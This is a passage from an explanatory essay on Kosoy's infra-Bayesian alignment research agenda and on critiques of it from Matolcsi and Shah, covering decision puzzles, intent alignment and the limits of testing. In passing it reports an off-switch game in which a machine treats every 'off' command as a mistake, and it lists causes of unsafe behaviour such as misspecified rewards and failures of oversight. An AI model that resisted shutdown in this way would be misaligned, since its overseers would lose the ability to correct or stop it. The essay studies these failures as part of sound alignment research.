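The agent's expected reward in the true environment is then at least this value minus the distance from μ to that environment. An agent with low regret against all such hypotheses approximately has this guarantee.

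She has also suggested that the physical world might be realizable in one sense. A *metacognitive agent*, a development of her earlier Turing reinforcement learning, can consider the hypothesis "the world behaves like this program" without running the whole program, by treating the program's outputs as facts it does not yet know. If the universe is computable, one of these hypotheses is exactly true. The mathematics is still non-realizable, because the agent cannot have a complete and correct hypothesis about what all programs output, which is uncomputable.

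### Puzzles about prediction

If decision puzzles have the same cause as failures of learning, solving non-realizability becomes more valuable. One puzzle that Kosoy discussed on AXRP is *counterfactual mugging*. Omega flips a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands tails, Omega pays the agent $1,000,000, but only if it predicts that the agent would have paid after heads. An agent that would pay gains an average of

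0.5 × 1,000,000 − 0.5 × 100 = $499,950,

and one that would refuse gains nothing. Yet an agent that sees heads and considers only its future rewards will refuse.

Kosoy treats this as a case of non-realizability, since an agent cannot fully model its own predictor. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave Omega's prediction unspecified and assign infinite reward to any outcome that proves the prediction wrong. The agent never observes such an outcome, so the hypothesis fits its experience. Because the agent plans for the worst case, it acts as if the prediction will be right and pays.

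This method does not solve every such puzzle. In a version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, the agent sees whether Omega has put $1,000,000 in one box, then decides whether to also take the $1,000 in the other. Suppose Omega expects the agent to take both if it sees the million. Omega then leaves the first box empty, so the agent never sees it full and the prediction can never be proved wrong. Kosoy described two repairs, one of which adds a little randomness to the agent's actions, but found both somewhat artificial.

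The connection with complexity is also looser than Kosoy's argument suggests. "Omega predicts correctly" is a short hypothesis that takes little computation. The usual formal setting excludes it because environments there respond only to the agent's actions, not to the policy behind them. A Bayesian whose hypotheses could depend on its policy, and who chose that policy before the coin flip, would also pay. So changing the form of the hypotheses may be enough to solve this puzzle. The same may be true of part of embedded agency. Kosoy observes that a person's values may not be about their inputs and outputs, which would remain a problem even for an agent that predicted its inputs perfectly.

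### Accepting the problem and doubting the solution

David Matolcsi, who also wrote a critical review of infra-Bayesianism, agrees that nobody has hypotheses that fully describe the world. But he suspects that infra-Bayesian laws would also have to be unfeasibly detailed for an agent to do well. If he is right, real systems can follow neither theory exactly, and the question is which theory helps us understand them better. He thinks infra-Bayesianism benefits from less detailed hypotheses but is unnecessarily pessimistic. He guesses that only the basic Bayesian idea, that agents update on evidence, will help people understand how advanced AI systems think. He can also imagine that the first AI systems able to threaten the world will not be very coherent.

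Matolcsi reports that Kosoy expects the theory's insights to carry over to real systems, seen as approximations of infra-Bayesian agents. Defenders reply to the charge of pessimism that the agent assumes the worst only about what its hypotheses leave open. If one of them limits the probability of a stroke in the next few seconds, the agent can learn this and stop planning for a stroke. Kosoy has also conjectured that a set of simple axioms implies the maximin rule, which she thinks would ease most doubts about it. These replies don't settle how detailed the laws must be, and Kosoy describes her search for a language of rich hypotheses that agents can feasibly compute with as still very much open.

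### Competing priorities

Shah also objects that researchers should start with *intent alignment*, which means building an AI that tries to do what its user wants, even if it sometimes makes mistakes. Using numbers he describes as made up, he supposes that intent alignment would reduce the risk of catastrophe from 10% to 3%, and that Kosoy's programme would reduce it to 1%. Researchers could first secure the larger reduction, from 10% to 3%, and then work on a better prior.

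He illustrates this with a fair coin that someone will flip 21 times. You have to say whether it landed heads more often than tails, but you can't see the flips unless you build a machine to report them. One machine is easy to build but misreports each flip with a probability of 1%. The other is perfect, but you have only a 50% chance of finishing it in time. Building the imperfect machine gives you the right answer about 97% of the time. Trying to build the perfect one gives you the right answer about 75% of the time, since you have to guess if you fail.

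The imperfect machine does so well because its errors are independent and rarely affect the majority. A missing hypothesis can produce errors that all point the same way, as in the off-switch game, where the machine treated every "off" command as a mistake. Kosoy made the related objection that a machine that infers a person's goals using the wrong model of human behaviour may pursue something entirely different while trying to do what the person wants. She asked how to distinguish this from a machine that is simply optimizing the wrong thing. Shah replied that such a machine would not count as intent aligned, but conceded that the concept has unclear cases. His priority is reasonable if designers can achieve intent alignment without an accurate model of people, but the failures of assistance games are a reason to doubt that they always can.

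Other critics question how soon the theory could help. One reviewer of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* preferred plans that rely on automating alignment research. Another asked what the automated researchers would work on, and suggested Kosoy's problems. Kosoy wrote in 2023 that she was fairly optimistic that her programme would lead to a solution, but that it was much harder to say whether the solution would arrive in time, with most of the work still to be done.

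### Systems that work without a stated prior

Present AI systems work even though their developers do not write down a prior that contains the truth, which seems to count against the importance of non-realizability. In the exchange with Shah, Kosoy pointed out that relatively simple deep learning algorithms, with little adaptation, can process images and speech, play many games and predict how proteins fold. She took this as evidence for her side, because a method that works in such different domains cannot depend on detailed assumptions about each of them, so a theorem with simple assumptions might explain its success.

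In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy considers it plausible that deep learning already uses something like a *frugal universal prior*. Such a prior favours simple hypotheses, is rich enough to include models of the real world, and lets an agent find good policies with feasible computation. On this view, present systems have a prior that nobody has written down. She gives deep learning theory a lower priority because many academics already study it and a breakthrough could make AI more capable before it is safe. She also notes that evolution selected humans for tasks such as gathering berries and escaping lions, yet people can write code and design rockets. She takes this as a hint that intelligent agents have some underlying guarantee. Deep learning and human abilities both suggest that broad learning is possible, but neither shows that the guarantee is infra-Bayesian.

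Good test results can support a guarantee that needs no prior. If a system passes 10,000 independent tests without a failure, we can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 0.03%. Like the agnostic results for random examples, this guarantee covers only new cases from the same source as the tests. A rare opportunity for an agent to do serious harm may never appear in testing.

*Learning Theory*, part of a research agenda that the UK's AI Security Institute published in 2025, describes this gap. A model may do well on its training loss and still act unsafely in a different setting, so success in training does not provide the guarantees we need. The listed causes include a shift in the inputs, an adversary's worst-case prompt, a misspecified reward signal and a failure of human oversight. Only some of these resemble a missing hypothesis. A system with the wrong reward can do harm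 even if its model of the world is perfect, and a failure of oversight may have nothing to do with what the system can represent.

More recent guarantees leave a similar gap. The 2026 theorem by Bengio, Richardson and colleagues measures danger using a posterior that may be wrong. Infra-Bayesianism cannot yet offer an alternative for large neural networks. Aryal and colleagues' agent handles only very small problems, so nobody can yet compare its guarantees with a large network's performance on the same task.
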